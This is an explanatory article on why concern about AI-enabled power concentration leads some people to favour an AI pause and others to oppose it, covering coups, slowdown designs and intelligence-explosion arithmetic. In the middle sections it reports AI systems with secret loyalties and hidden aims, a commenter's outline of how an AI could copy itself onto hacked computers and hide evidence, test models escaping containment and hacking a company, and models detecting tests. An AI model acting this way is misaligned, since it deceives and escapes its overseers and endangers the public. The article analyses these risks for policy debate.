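# Why fear of concentrated power leads some people to support an AI pause and others to oppose it

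## What are the two sides disagreeing about?

Since 2023, researchers, politicians and company executives have argued about whether the world should slow or halt development of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Much of the argument is about safety, above all whether people could keep such systems under control, but some of it is about power. Advanced AI may let a company, a government or a handful of people do with machines what has always taken the cooperation of many others, and whoever gains that ability might be very hard to remove. A lasting shift of economic, political or military control to a very small number of people or organisations is usually called power concentration. Some people who worry about it want AI to slow down before anyone gains that much control. Others think a slowdown would itself give control to the companies already in the lead, or to the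 governments that enforce it.

US senator Bernie Sanders, who has spent his career attacking the political influence of the very rich, introduced a bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to stop the construction of data centres, the buildings full of specialised chips where companies train and run AI. In *Press Play To Continue*, Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, opposes both the bill and the idea of a pause. He counts worry about concentrated power among the motives of the loose coalition behind such proposals, along with jobs, the environment and grievances against technology companies. But he does not want a few people to control AI either. Among other things, he likes that several private companies lead the field, rather than a government or a single monopolist, and that liberal democracies control most of the supply chain. He argues that stopping the industry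 now could lead it to regroup on worse terms in places where democratic voters have no influence over it.

Power is only part of Leicht's case, and many of his other reasons concern how Congress works. But Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in a written debate in September 2023 that centralised power was the biggest threat from AI, whether dictators or corporations held it, according to *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post that reviewed the debate. Pope favoured rules that would help small developers catch up with large ones, and opposed rules that would concentrate AI in a few supposedly safer companies.

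Sanders and Pope have similar fears but favor different policies. One reason is that "concentrated power" can refer to power held by different people or institutions. Another is that "slowdown" covers measures with little in common, so a person can consistently support some and fear others.

### Whose power?

A company is the most obvious candidate to hold concentrated power, because only a few firms train the most capable models at any given time. In 2026 these frontier developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Five days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the industry slow down, Dave Karpf (2026) argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* against letting Amodei set the speed of the field. Karpf agreed with him that a race among a handful of unrestrained companies was likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but he pointed out that Anthropic was winning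 that race and questioned whether the industry should police itself at all.

A government could hold the power instead. It already has police, armies and tax records, and AI could let it use them with fewer people. Amodei's June 2026 essay on AI and national power treats the state as both a legitimate protector and a possible apparatus of tyranny, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. This fear matters for a pause because somebody has to enforce one. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI founders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that stopping the creation of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work.

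A small group inside a company or government could take control from the rest. A president with a few officials, or a chief executive with a few engineers, has always needed thousands of others to carry out orders, and those others could refuse. If AI systems did the work, that check would disappear. People who study this possibility call it an AI-enabled coup.

Another fear is that a foreign state will gain this power. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He means China in particular. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his condition that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

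These fears conflict once somebody proposes a specific policy. A pause only in the United States would restrain the companies that worry Karpf but leave Chinese developers free to continue. A worldwide pause, with inspectors tracking every advanced chip, would do more to address Amodei's worry about China, but it would also give governments a new means of control. So we can infer little about someone's view of a pause from their fear of concentrated power unless we know whose power they fear.

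All of these holders are human. Loss of control is a separate danger, in which AI systems pursue ends that no person chose and nobody can stop them. Ojha, in *Dario’s Treebeard Problem*, puts the difference well: AI systems might behave badly on their own, or they might work very efficiently for institutions that already have the means to coerce people. The remedies differ too. Alignment research, the technical work on making AI systems do what their developers intend, would reduce the danger of losing control if it succeeded. It would also give a would-be dictator a more dependable tool. (Success may not be enough even for control. In November 2026 Altman and Brockman wrote that a perfectly aligned system could still be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, as The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes them.)

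People often conflate loss of control over AI with concentration of power, because a pause might help with both. David Manheim, who took part in the 2023 debate, concluded that the participants disagreed mostly about predictions and much less about values. Those optimistic about alignment opposed a pause, and most of the pessimists were open to evidence that particular systems were safe. That seems a fair description of a dispute over loss of control, but it leaves out anyone who worries most about the people who control AI, because good news about alignment doesn't address that worry.

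### Kinds of slowdown

A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the pace of frontier AI development. A pause is the strictest kind, a halt to training AI systems above some level of capability or computing power, for a fixed or open-ended period. Neither would switch off the systems people already use. Luisa Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, points out that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and everyone could go on using ChatGPT as before. The companies would therefore also keep whatever power today's models give them.

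Slowdowns differ in whom they bind, and a single firm can adopt one on its own. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continued. Amodei called the delay very substantial, because the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This gap, called the lead, is the number of months a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability, and a firm that stops alone uses it up.

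The leading firms could instead stop together. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. Whenever a model fails, its developer suspends certain research and tells the others, who suspend theirs as well until they have adequate precautions in place. No government needs to act, although competitors who agree to hold back together may breach competition law.

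A pause could be a law in one country, like the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, with restrictions on chip exports to hold other countries back. It could also be a treaty among all countries, or as many as will sign, and most participants in the 2023 debate had something like this in mind. Governments would ban the training of models above a threshold, such as the computing power used to train GPT-4, track high-performance chips, and refuse to sell them to countries that didn't sign. Leicht thinks one refusal would be enough to make the treaty fail, because everyone else's chips, money and researchers would naturally move to the country that refused.

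What the rule restricts matters just as much. The most discussed target is the training run, and its most convenient measure is compute, the computing power it uses. A government could set a ceiling on compute and raise it slowly. Rodriguez compares this to limiting a car's fuel, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine. Her example is DeepSeek, the Chinese company that matched the best American models in early 2025, reportedly with a fraction of the computing power. A ban on new data centres acts earlier and is easier to check from outside, but it also hurts the hospitals and shops that would have used them to run existing models.

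A rule could allow training but restrict release. This poses a problem for people worried about concentrated power, because a company allowed to build a very capable model but not to sell it would have something nobody else has. A rule could also restrict the use of AI in AI research. Amodei has asked Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to build the next one, and Anthropic has begun a 14-day wait of its own. Such restrictions target recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help produce more capable AI systems and people do less and less of the work.

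The last difference is how the restriction ends, and the 2023 debate remains the best guide to the options. A simple pause ends on a set date. A "surgical" pause begins just before AI becomes dangerous and lasts slightly less than the leader's lead. If the West were two years ahead of China, for example, it could stop for just under two years and still finish first. Supporters of this approach admit that nobody may know when danger is close or how long the lead is. A regulatory pause ends when a competent agency, like those that approve medicines, is ready to inspect new models. A total stop has no planned end, though even its defenders in that debate could hope for a few decades at most, because better chips and methods would eventually make training possible on ordinary machines. Rodriguez describes safety checkpoints, which let each developer continue once it proves that its model is under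 control. She likes the logic but doubts the tests, because models can now often detect testing.

How a pause ends affects how power is distributed afterwards. A surgical pause uses up nearly all of the leader's advantage. People who fear the leader will see that as a benefit, while people who fear the country in second place will see it as the main drawback.

Many arguments about "the pause" are about which of these measures is being proposed. Manheim said he was most surprised in 2023 by how misleading the terms were, and that many opponents were against something supporters weren't proposing. The confusion persists. Amodei calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but says in the same essay that the industry must slow down. These positions are consistent because he wants waiting periods and outside inspection, with training continuing in between.

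Clearer terms would not settle every disagreement, though. Leicht knows that careful pause advocates want an enforceable treaty, but he predicts that Congress, in a hurry before an election, would pass the domestic ban and leave the treaty for later. Advocates would then get a different kind of slowdown from the one they campaigned for.

### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 statements

The public argument began in March 2023, when the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Thousands of scientists, businesspeople and others signed it, asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. Hardly anyone seems to have wanted exactly that. When Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised the September 2023 debate on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try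 to do good by careful reasoning, he could find nobody to defend the letter's proposal, although many participants had signed it. Most participants thought the companies needed more than six months to prepare their next large model anyway. The debaters all considered AI dangerous, but their positions ranged from a total stop to no pause at all. Unlike most of them, Pope focused on power.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a letter that made a broader demand. It called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports building it. More than 50,000 people had signed when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the letter.

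On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI developers, including Amodei, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, notes that it came a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a closed environment and hacked another company. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to deliberately pace automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to stop, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, and they disagreed among themselves. Danny Sawyer of Google wrote that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred planning to panicking. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, hoped the companies would design the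 mechanisms themselves before the government stepped in.

That same summer another open letter defended open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Willison (2026) noticed that Anthropic had not signed it. Three days later the company published its own position. In it, Amodei said Anthropic had never advocated banning such models, but he warned of their misuse and of authoritarian governments getting ahead.

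The chief executives followed on 12 September, when Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He said the idea had made little sense in 2023, when nobody could have used the extra time well, but that AI's growing part in building its successors and the July attack had since changed his mind. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest developers had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

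AI company leaders returned to the subject on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release. Amodei set out principles for a law, including giving the government power to block the training or release of AI models. Altman and Brockman, who had co-written a 2023 piece about a global surveillance regime, now argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on human control of AI.

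When the leading companies asked for limits, their motives became part of the dispute. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that firms shape to serve themselves. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wrote that Anthropic's standard of safety was "still woefully inadequate". Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports no new laws in the eleven weeks between Amodei's first essay and his second. In early December Congress was still negotiating bills to tighten chip export controls.

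## Why would advanced AI concentrate power in the first place?

Most people who worry about concentrated power, whatever they think of a pause, start from the premise that leaders have always needed helpers who could refuse, and that AI could do the helpers' work instead. Anthropic accepts this premise in the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. It therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab requires, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks.

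### Why rulers need other people

In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who studies AI strategy at Forethought, follows the political scientist Naunihal Singh in treating a military coup as a contest over expectations. Soldiers don't want to fight each other, so each tries to end up on the winning side. Plotters seize radio stations and government buildings to convince everyone else that they have already won. Sometimes they call the senior commanders together, announce that everyone present supports the coup, and see whether anyone objects. Since nobody wants to be the first to resist, a tenth of the army can succeed against the wishes of the rest.

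Taking power therefore requires fewer willing helpers than one might expect, but keeping it requires many more. In Davidson's example, Ghana's military government alienated people the country needed to function well, and became so unpopular that it eventually gave way to a more democratic one. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely see even an attempt, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Democracies are more vulnerable to an elected leader who gradually packs the courts and the legislature with supporters, as happened in Venezuela. Even such a leader needs a broad coalition, which limits what he can do openly.

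Large economic projects need cooperation too. Hadshar points out in *Extreme power concentration* that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Anyone attempting something on that scale has had to persuade the workers that it was at least acceptable. Governments also depend on their citizens for tax, which gives them a selfish reason to keep those citizens healthy and productive. If most revenue came from a few AI companies, that reason would disappear. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, compares this to oil states, whose rulers can neglect their people because they don't need their labour. The paper exaggerates how poor people in some of those states are, since Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich. The comparison still works politically, because a ruler with oil money can be generous and still not have to answer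 to anybody.

### How AI could replace them

Davidson and his co-authors consider AI systems that outperform the best human experts in skills that matter for seizing power, such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and that can also run robots able to do a soldier's job. They acknowledge that these abilities were far beyond anything available in 2025. They see three risk factors for a coup if such systems arrive.

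The most direct route to concentrated power is an AI workforce with "singular loyalty", which obeys one leader ahead of the law or the institution he leads. This wouldn't require trickery, because today's military AI follows instructions and leaves its human operators responsible for staying within the law. If an army replaced those operators with AI and changed nothing else, the machines would obey whoever was at the top. Training them to refuse illegal orders is harder than it sounds. Somebody would have to decide what they should do when a court and a president disagree about what the law is, and machines cautious enough to prevent every coup might be too cautious to be useful.

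An AI system could also be secretly loyal to one person while appearing to work for the institution that uses it. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims until they get a chance to act on them. In 2025 this kind of deception was basic and easy to detect, and Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very hard to build it into a prominent model unnoticed. They expect that to change once AI systems do most AI development. A chief executive could tell the current systems to make the next generation loyal to him, with no human engineers to notice, and each generation could pass the loyalty on until one of them controlled weapons. Methods for detecting hidden loyalties will also improve, but auditors outside the company may have weaker AI than the company does and may not get to see the training data.

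The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, where a few people have much better AI than everyone else. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and in 2025 nothing required them to disclose what those models could do. Recent events make longer delays more plausible. In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told the news site Axios that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most capable models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that one option under discussion was to keep future models for internal use only. Employees who favour this are trying to prevent harm, but the policy would give company executives the kind of access that Davidson and colleagues fear.

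It's less clear how much exclusive access would help someone seize power. Davidson told Daniel Filan, the AXRP interviewer, that studies of AI persuasion had surprised him, including one in which AI systems posing as people on a Reddit debating forum did better than nearly all the human commenters. He was recalling the figures from memory, though, and Filan expected the researchers never to publish the study because it had broken the forum's rules. Davidson thought skill at strategic planning would come later, because developers can check automatically whether code works, but a political manoeuvre plays out over years in a complicated society, and it's hard to tell which move made the difference.

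The number of AI workers matters as well as their skill. Davidson and colleagues use a forecast from Epoch, a research group that measures trends in AI, that by 2030 the largest AI company will have computing power equal to about 100 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip performs roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at 40% use they would together perform about 10²³. Estimates of how much computation a human brain does range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Dividing the company's total by these figures gives between 1 million and 10 billion AI workers, each able to work around the clock. Even 1 million is more than the number of soldiers in most countries' armies. The calculation assumes that AI will use computing power as efficiently as a brain does, but it could be more or less efficient.

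### One route to a coup

Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this could end in a coup, including hacking an automated army or secretly building a private one. Both require AI far better than anyone else's. There is also a simpler route, in which a president would need only a badly designed chain of command.

In Davidson's version, tension between the United States and China leads the American military to hurriedly deploy autonomous drones and robots. The president says that they should obey the commander-in-chief, as drones always have. Critics warn that this would let him stage a coup, but he gets his way because he has punished opponents before, the emergency is real, and the danger sounds theoretical. Davidson thinks the US Constitution is clearly meant to limit a president's control of the military, but he isn't confident that its text would prevent this, because its writers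 didn't anticipate robot soldiers.

After that, without having to announce anything, the president starts to ignore the courts and the legislature when they get in his way. When people protest, he orders the robots to clear the streets, which human soldiers might have refused to do. He uses AI systems to replace officials who won't cooperate. He would probably use as little force as possible, because it helps him if people still see his government as legitimate. Eventually it becomes obvious that nobody can remove him. Davidson suggests that this might work even if only 10% of the army's machines are loyal to him, provided the other 90% respond to a constitutional crisis by doing nothing.

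This route depends on armies buying robots that can fully replace soldiers, and on a legislature failing to settle in advance whom the robots obey. It doesn't require one company to be far ahead of its rivals, or AI with superhuman political skill. Because it depends on a gap in the law, it is easier to foresee than a secret loyalty, and easier to prevent with a law about military command.

### Would the AI obey?

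All of this assumes that AI systems will do what their owners want. Quintin Pope argued in the 2023 debate that they would, which was much of the reason he feared centralised power. He compared the ways people control each other with the ways developers control AI, and thought developers had the advantage in each case.

People influence one another through offers, threats and arguments, which change what the other person sees and hears. A developer can do this to an AI model through prompting, the text or other input the model receives. The developer controls all of that input, can try many versions, starting fresh each time, and can study the model's internals to find the version that works best. Parents and schools can shape how a child learns only crudely, whereas developers choose a model's data, decide which of its actions to reward, and test the result in millions of situations. Developers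 can also change a model's internal processing directly. An employer can't put electrodes in an employee's brain to make her more devoted to her job, but Pope pointed out that the equivalent is routine in AI research.

He also expected control of AI to improve much faster than control of people. Researchers can restore a model to its original state after every experiment and try again. The model has no legal rights, and studying how to control it sounds more respectable than studying how to control people. Spending $50 million to make a model perfectly obedient would also be worthwhile because a company can copy the model, while spending that much on one person would be a waste.

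Pope thought that billionaires were not enormously more intelligent than anyone else and had to hire people with opinions of their own. He thought that once governments, companies and rich individuals could turn money directly into loyal intelligence, they could build societies more centralised than any in history. Past a certain point, he doubted that such societies could recover. He thought GPT-4, the best model of the time, could already identify forbidden opinions in people's messages, but that dictators lacked the equipment to collect all the messages.

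Commenters replied that Pope was describing weak systems. One predicted that models would keep getting easier to control until one could reverse the trend itself. The commenter argued that a system with human-level ability could copy itself elsewhere and hide the evidence, because it would run on ordinary computers, which human hackers regularly break into through misconfigured settings and outdated software. The commenter added that the system could also use Pope's methods of control, since it could edit its own memories and desires more easily than a person can.

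Pope answered that AI systems need to escape only because they start out captive, unlike human employees, so the possibility of escape hardly made them less controllable than people. He also thought that a model's wants come from its training data, and that developers could avoid data that would teach it to want to escape. He believed GPT-4 behaved well because OpenAI had trained it to, while the commenter thought it was too weak to do anything else. Another commenter noticed that they were partly discussing different things. Pope was mostly asking how hard it is to make an AI system want what its developer wants, and his critic was asking whether anyone could contain a system that didn't.

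The incidents of 2026 are better evidence on containment. In addition to the July attack by two escaped test models, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. In September an internal model bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet without permission, Business Standard reports. OpenAI had every advantage on Pope's list and still didn't get the behaviour it wanted, which counts against his expectation that simple training methods would keep working as models improved. The incidents don't show that the models wanted power, or that OpenAI had lost the ability to stop them. The company paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models, and said the pause had set it back against competitors.

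Davidson argues in the AXRP interview that unreliable AI would protect people from a would-be dictator only if he knew it was unreliable. A president who knows that his robots might disobey would be foolish to depend on them. But if he wrongly believes they are loyal, he can go ahead with the coup, and the AI systems can take power from him later. So although Pope and his critics disagree about who would end up in control, power could become concentrated whichever side is right.

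### Why so few companies build the best models

Davidson couldn't think of an arms manufacturer that had attempted a coup. A manufacturer's weapons are useless without soldiers, who are loyal to the state, and armies buy from several suppliers, who would all have to conspire. An AI company that supplied autonomous weapons wouldn't need the soldiers, but it might still need to conspire with other companies, depending on how many could build such systems.

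Few organisations can build the most advanced AI at present, mainly because of cost. In *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026), an AI safety researcher compares today's models to the IBM mainframes of the 1960s. Hobbyists in California hoped that small, cheap computers would replace the mainframes and spread their power, and the personal computer largely fulfilled that hope. AI has so far moved in the opposite direction. Its developers rely on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve as companies spend more on computing power, data and electricity. The researcher worries that this makes concentration the "default path", because only a few organisations can pay. But they argue that voters and legislators can choose a different outcome, since scaling laws predict how capable a model will be and don't determine who may use it.

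Davidson and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the largest training run would cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027. The data centres could cost hundreds of billions. Once a model exists, serving another customer costs very little by comparison. A market with high initial costs and low costs per customer tends towards natural monopoly, in which one large supplier can undercut any smaller one, as often happens with water pipes or railways. The leaders can also raise far more money than a newcomer. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.3 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

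Most available counts put the number of frontier developers at three. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of scientific knowledge. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of the language-model use that businesses bought through programming interfaces. The list of leaders leaves out companies a few months behind, and the 88% figure measures sales, which can differ a good deal from capability.

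The number of leading AI companies could fall. If AI systems take over AI research, the first company to reach that point might pull away from the rest. That company could then use its advantage to buy up chips, lobby for restrictions on its competitors or even sabotage them. A government might also merge the companies into one national project for security, as a US congressional commission has already proposed. A financial crash could reduce competition without anyone planning it. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that dominant firms could absorb rivals weakened by a railway-style bust. Executives could also replace their researchers with AI systems, so very few people might control even an industry with several competitors.

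### What spreads power, and where the argument is weakest

The high training costs that favour large companies are spread over many uses. A model that cost a billion dollars to train can answer a question for a tiny fraction of that, so skills that once belonged to a few expensive experts can become available to almost anyone. Pope took this argument from the economics writer Noah Smith and considered it one of the strongest reasons to expect AI to reduce inequality. Prices for a given level of ability also tend to fall, because developers learn to get the same results from smaller models and less computing power. DeepSeek's success in 2025 showed that a company could follow the leaders without matching their spending, although that doesn't mean it could have led.

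Low running costs put a capable AI assistant within reach of most people, but they also allow the owner of a data centre to run millions of them. Parekh estimates that one 36-hour research run inside a leading AI company uses about 31 million tokens, the small pieces of text in which models process language. That would cost about $1,250 at the highest list prices. Someone using a $200-a-month subscription to its limit would get about 3 million tokens over the same period. This tenfold gap isn't alarming in itself, and many businesses could afford to close it, but a company that owns the chips could run a great many such projects at once, possibly with a model that it doesn't sell to anyone.

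Competition has held up better than Davidson and colleagues feared. In November 2026, according to Zvi's *AI #195*, OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one broad index of capability and was three points behind on another. Google and the Chinese developer of Qwen had just released new models. There was no sign yet in the released models that one company was pulling away from the others, though a company might have a larger lead in its unreleased models. Even if several companies stay at the same level, power is still far from widely shared. Open-weight models spread access further, but they lag behind the best closed ones.

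Hadshar lists other developments that could keep power spread out. AI research might not speed up dramatically once machines do it, or the acceleration might stop before the leader got far ahead. Companies might rely less on huge training runs and more on giving a model extra computing power while it works on a problem, which smaller firms can afford. Better AI could also help citizens follow what their governments are doing and combine their preferences into decisions. She thinks society could adapt given time, but worries that AI might improve too quickly.

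Forecasts differ on how quickly that will happen. According to Hadshar, leading AI researchers collectively give a 50% chance that AI will be able to automate every human task by 2047. In November 2026, Hashim and colleagues reported that some people expected AI to be able to build its own successors without help by the summer of 2027. Even if the faster forecast is right, AI wouldn't necessarily replace soldiers and factory workers that soon, because their jobs are physical and people or machines would first have to build the robots to do them. The argument about coups depends on that physical replacement much more than the argument about companies getting rich does.

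The weakest step in the argument is from a temporary advantage to a permanent one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a leading company or country could make its lead permanent by seizing sources of power that nobody has yet exploited. That is possible, but it depends on technologies that don't exist, and the rest of the world still has a lot of power to defend itself with. Hadshar notes that no country today earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%. A coup leader who seized one government would still be far from controlling the others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly objects that concentration alone doesn't establish permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts it has to explain why elections, courts, rival companies and foreign governments would all fail to correct the problem.

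Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could replace the people who would otherwise correct a concentration of power, and that a coup in the country with the best AI might let its leaders dominate other countries. But each part of that explanation depends on other conditions, including loyal machines, widespread military robots and a large enough lead in AI. Davidson has put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years at about 10%, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. This is his own judgement, since there are no past AI-enabled coups to calculate it from.

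## Why do some people who fear concentrated power want AI to slow down?

Some people who fear concentrated power want AI to slow down so that one company's commercial lead doesn't become political power. The leading AI companies are usually only a few months apart, and so far that lead has meant a somewhat better product. These people expect it to matter far more if AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up. The company in front could then have systems that nobody else could match, and courts, legislatures and foreign governments might have no time to respond.

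### How a few months could become a large advantage

Suppose a company's AI capability doubles every T months. Capability here means something countable, such as how much useful research the company's AI systems can do in a day. Suppose also that a follower reaches each level L months after the leader. In those L months the leader's capability doubles L/T times, so:

ratio of leader to follower = 2^(L/T)

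If capability doubles once a year, an AI developer with a four-month lead is 2^(4/12), or about 1.26, times as capable as its follower, which customers might hardly notice. The same four-month lead makes it twice as capable if capability doubles every four months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month.

The gap widens while the leader has sped up and the follower hasn't. Imagine two companies whose AI capabilities double once a year, with the follower four months behind. The leader then automates its research and begins to double every month. Two months later it is about four and a half times as capable as the follower. After four months, when the follower automates its own research, the leader is 16 times as capable, and the ratio stays there while both companies double monthly. If the follower never sped up, it would need another four years to reach the level the leader had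 at the end of those four months.

Rodriguez uses similar reasoning to explain why a company may be afraid to pause alone. If OpenAI paused for a month today, its competitors would gain about a month. But if Anthropic's AI could do all of Anthropic's research, thousands of copies working around the clock could do several months' worth during that month. Rodriguez concludes that somebody needs to set rules for all the companies.

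The formula assumes that both companies grow at the same rate once they have sped up. If the leader kept growing faster, perhaps because it could afford more chips, the gap would keep widening. If the follower could copy what the leader had already worked out, the gap would shrink. The formula also assumes that the lead stays the same in months, but a company can lose four months by training a disappointing model. Progress might also hit a ceiling, which the follower would reach four months after the leader, and the ratio would then fall to one. Even a huge advantage would last only four months in that case, unless the leader used it in time to get something more durable.

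The assumption that capability converts into power is harder to test. A company whose AI does 16 times as much research doesn't have 16 times as many soldiers or votes. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals worldwide. We can't determine from a capability ratio alone whether somebody has such a lead. Taking over a single country may need much less, since a tenth of an army can be enough if the rest don't intervene.

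In the AXRP interview, Davidson said that a president with exclusive access to better AI would most obviously use it to get advice on how to fill the army and the government with loyal machines. The president could skip that step only by building weapons secretly in automated factories, which Davidson thought depended on the more science-fiction-like claims about superintelligence. A company would face a further difficulty, because Davidson expects armed forces to use hundreds of different AI systems on hundreds of kinds of equipment, with contractors checking the designs and security staff looking for foreign spies. He thought it might be very hard to know in advance whether one company's AI could secretly control all that equipment.

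### How fast could progress become?

Whether a one-month doubling time is realistic depends on how much AI could speed up its own development. Davidson and colleagues use Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, software improvements alone would produce as much progress as three years at recent rates. If that happened, a company four months ahead would have a lead like that of ChatGPT over GPT-2, which struggled to stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. More or better chips would widen the gap further.

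Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. Three years of progress in one year is three times the usual speed, which shortens a doubling time of twelve months to four, so a four-month lead gives a factor of two. Ten years of progress in one year shortens the doubling time to about five weeks, and the same lead gives a factor of ten. A doubling time of one month, which gives a factor of 16, is faster still, so these odds imply less than a 20% chance that it would last a year.

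All of this assumes that capability now doubles every twelve months. If it already doubles every four months, tripling the speed of progress raises the value of a four-month lead from a factor of two to a factor of eight. Anyone using the formula should therefore say what they are measuring and how fast it grows now.

The forecasts are rough. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* describes its model as "a back-of-the-envelope calculation" and puts little faith in the specific numbers. The forecasts do help show what more capability would consist of. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that a million-fold improvement might mean a thousand times as many copies of an AI system, each thinking four times as fast and with considerably more skill. A company that started with 30,000 AI researchers, each as capable as a top human expert and thinking at 30 times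 human speed, would end up with 30 million thinking at 120 times human speed. Ignoring the added skill, the company would go from the equivalent of 900,000 human experts to 3.6 billion.

The acceleration would come from a feedback loop. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, and those researchers improve the software again. But each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Doubling the efficiency of its software gives a company twice as many AI researchers, so progress speeds up if the next doubling takes less than twice as much work and slows down if it takes more. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling took 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second would take nine months and the third a little under seven, and in theory an unlimited number of doublings would fit into four years. If each took three times as much work, the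 second would take 18 months and the third 27.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, looked at how much past research effort had improved AI algorithms and concluded that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. They also considered two things that might slow it down. Training a new system from scratch takes months, and testing new ideas often takes a lot of computing power, however many researchers there are. They thought companies could find ways around both problems. Their study is better evidence that a runaway loop is possible than that one will happen. Computing power also grew every year in the period they studied, so it's hard to know how much adding researchers alone would have improved the algorithms.

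According to Rodriguez, OpenAI says its agents already do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. OpenAI's research isn't necessarily four times as fast as a result, because the agents may do the easier tasks and their experiments still have to wait for chips.

The kind of feedback loop also affects who gains from it. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) expect an explosion driven by software alone to concentrate power in one company or country, because it could happen inside a few data centres without new supplies from outside. They expect a "full-stack" explosion, in which AI also improves chips and expands the industry that makes them, to spread power across many countries and industries. Chip-making depends on suppliers all over the world, and any of them could refuse to sell or demand a share of the benefits. So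 someone who expects AI to transform the economy through better chips and more factories has less reason to fear the leading company than someone who expects a sudden jump in software.

### Courts and legislatures work at human speed

A slowdown would also help judges, legislators, voters and foreign diplomats, who aren't competing in AI but may have to restrain those who are. The same arithmetic applies to them, with their reaction time in place of the follower's delay. If a law takes a year to pass, the AI systems it covers will be twice as capable by the time it takes effect if capability doubles every twelve months, eight times as capable if it doubles every four months, and 4,096 times as capable if it doubles every month. Growth that fast might well stop before the year ended, but the law would still cover systems very different from those the legislature had debated.

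Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, he said that social progress is "limited by the humans who are only thinking at 1x speed", while AI systems might think a hundred times faster. He expected the pace of social change to fall somewhere in between, because people would have fast AI assistants to advise them. Such advice helps only if voters and judges have assistants about as good as those of the people they are trying to restrain.

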